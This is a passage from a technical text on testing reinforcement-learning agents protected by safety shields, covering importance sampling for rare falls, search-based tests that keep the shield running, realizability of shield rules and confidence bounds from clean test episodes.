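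Suppose a robot falls only if a gust hits it on each of three steps, and each gust has a probability of 0.01. The robot then falls once in a million crossings. If the simulator raises the probability of a gust to 0.5, the robot falls in one crossing out of eight. Each of these falls counts with a weight of

`(0.01 / 0.5)^3 = 0.000008`

and the estimated rate is 0.125 × 0.000008, which is again one in a million. A thousand crossings would include about 125 falls and give the rate with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary testing would need a million crossings to see one fall on average.

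The correction requires the true probability of a gust, so an error in the simulator carries over to the estimate. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the robot can fall in another way that the altered simulator rarely produces.

### Applying a search to a shielded policy

The shield has to run in every test, because it changes the agent's actions and therefore the states that follow. A list of the main policy's failures goes out of date as soon as the shield is on, since the shield can turn failures into passes and passes into failures. Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect without a shield when they took 4,547 parking tests recorded during training and repeated them with the finished agent. More than half of the recorded failures (71) now passed, and 20 recorded passes now failed.

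If a test starts in the middle of an episode, the developer also has to restore the shield's memory, such as the number of seconds the water tank's shield has counted.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) keeps the shield in the loop in this way. The study tests six safety filters (a common term for shields in control engineering) on one simulated humanoid task. It holds the task, random seeds and evaluation fixed while injecting attacks, so any change in the results comes from the filter or the attack.

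Each test should start in a state that the shielded policy can reach. Altering a state directly may put the agent inside a wall, and a collision there is no evidence against the policy. Replaying a sequence of actions, as Tappler and colleagues do, shows that the state can occur, but the shield might have blocked one of those actions. A more reliable test lets the search vary only ordinary starting conditions and disturbances, while the shielded policy chooses every action.

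To rule out tests that no agent could pass, Kang and colleagues count a failure only if an independently trained policy completes the task from the same start. This prevents false alarms, but it also discards real failures in situations that are difficult for both policies. Tappler and colleagues exclude doomed states because an agent placed in one cannot avoid failing. But an absolute shield is supposed to block the action that leads into such a state, so the search should start early enough to test whether the shielded policy reaches one by itself.

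A search should use the simulator's own state to judge whether a run failed. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that shares corrupted camera images, a map or an internal state with the planner can repeat the planner's error. Similarly, a search that uses the shield's critic, as in the experiment by Le and colleagues, can repeat the shield's error. In Maze and Navigation2, the search could instead compute robustness from the distance to the nearest wall, which does not depend on the critic.

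The developer also needs to record whether each run met the intended hazard, as well as whether it ended in a violation. *EAST* (2026), a study of safety tests for simulated robots, injected faults into 1,600 runs. The robot violated a safety requirement in 699 runs and met the intended hazard without a violation in 531. The remaining 370 runs fit neither description. Counting every run without a violation as safe would give 901 safe runs, but 370 of those do not show the robot handling the hazard safely.

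Finally, the search should target states where the shield has no safe action to offer or the fallback policy fails. A shield with accurate risk estimates can deal with the other states, so the remaining violations are likely to be concentrated here. One suitable score for a run is the highest risk that its best available action ever had:

`score = max over t of [ min over a of Q_risk(s_t, a) ]`

If the threshold is 0.3 and the least risky action at some step has an estimated risk of 0.4, the run has reached a state with no permitted action. The critic can guide the search this way as long as the simulator is used to determine whether the run fails.

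However, this score will not reveal dangers that the critic misses. Finding them requires a second search, which minimises the real distance to a wall but considers only runs in which the shield never intervenes. A collision in such a run shows that the critic underestimated a danger.

To test the fallback policy, the developer can count how often it takes over and how often the agent then gets out of danger. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting this recovery success rate. On the conveyor belt, it would show that the five-step shield never recovers once it detects the danger.

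### A gap that 500 test episodes never reached

A search for states without a permitted action can find nothing even if such states exist. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, document a possible case. Their robot crosses an unknown room using 23 lidar readings, and at each step it chooses how far to move and how far to turn. The shield enforces two sets of rules:

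- Collision rules limit movement towards nearby obstacles. For example, they forbid a right turn if an obstacle is too close for the robot to complete it.
- Loop rules forbid the robot to repeat an action in the same place for a certain time. Kim and colleagues added them because the collision rules alone could leave a robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle.

To apply the loop rules, the shield keeps a queue of the robot's recent positions and actions. It divides the possible positions and actions into cells and blocks an action if the queue already has an entry from the same position cell and action cell.

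The two sets of rules can conflict. If obstacles leave the robot no option except to stand still, it can do so once, but the loop rule forbids it at the next step, and no permitted action remains.

A set of rules is realizable if this can never happen. Let o be the sensor readings, h the shield's memory, a the action and φ the rules. Realizability requires that

`for every o and h, there is an a such that φ(a, o, h) holds`

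Satisfiability is a much weaker condition, as it requires only that one combination of o, h and a obeys the rules. The rules for the indoor robot in the previous section are satisfiable but not realizable, because they forbid all three actions when there are obstacles close on both sides.

Kim and colleagues check realizability with a solver before they deploy the shield. Such a check may never finish for rules that combine real numbers with memory, so they use only rules for which the current state and action determine everything relevant about the next state. For these rules, the check always returns an answer.

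They also ran the shielded robot for 500 episodes in each of nine configurations, without checking realizability first. The table shows the number of episodes in which the shield found no permitted action:

| Length of the queue | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer queue blocks more actions, while smaller cells make each entry block less. With 30 action cells, the robot always had a permitted action, even with a queue of 100. Yet the formal check showed that this configuration is not realizable, meaning that for some readings and queue contents, no action obeys the rules.

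The likely reason is the length of the queue. If there are 30 action cells, a robot that stays in one place can use up all of them in 30 steps. A queue of 100 can then block every cell, while a queue of 13 can block at most 13. In the 500 episodes, the robot apparently never stayed in one place long enough to use up every cell.

The clean episodes still provide some information. With p as the probability of running out of actions in an episode, setting the chance of 500 clean independent episodes, (1 − p)^500, to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

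`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006`

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a fleet of robots that completes 10,000 episodes a day would run out of permitted actions in about 60 of them. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean episodes, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean episodes.

The limit applies only to episodes like those in the test, with the same agent and the same random choice of rooms, starting points and targets. A robot in a narrow storeroom might run out of actions far more often. The car's speed rule shows how large the difference can be. In the competition, random testing found no violation of this rule in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Those 15,000 simulations put the violation rate for random inputs below 0.02%, but a driver who keeps the throttle fully open breaks the rule.

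The formal check covers every combination of readings and memory, including those that the shielded robot can never reach, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too cautious. The gap in the last configuration might therefore never matter in practice. Running out of permitted actions is also not the same as a collision, because the loop rules may forbid a physically safe action, such as standing still. A developer could search for a way to steer the robot into the combination that breaks the rules. If the search failed, the robot might still be able to reach that combination, and shortening the queue would be the simpler solution.

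### What a search and a proof can each settle

In later tests of a realizable shield, Kim and colleagues found failures that the formal check does not cover. To create an unsafe agent, they withheld the lidar readings from the policy. Without a shield, the agent collided in 78% of episodes. With a shield enforcing both sets of rules, it still collided in about 1%, or roughly five of 500 episodes. They attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view and say that more lidar beams would prevent them. The check guarantees a permitted action for every possible set of readings, but an obstacle between two beams may not appear in the readings.

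A search can find violations in a policy that passed verification against an incomplete model. Marzari and colleagues consider verification essential for safety-critical uses because it can find violations that no test has reached.

Testing can also improve verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which counterexamples from testing are used to refine the abstraction and the conditions to verify. Manganaris and colleagues describe an earlier example for self-driving cars, by Dreossi and colleagues (2019). It alternates between searching for violations in the control system, using a simplified model of the car's vision, and searching for errors in the vision network itself. The errors found in the network are then used to correct the simplified model.

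Le and colleagues could use a confirmed collision in Maze in the same way. They would add the colliding run to the recordings, rebuild the graph and run Storm again. If Storm now reported a violation, the missing recording would explain the earlier pass.
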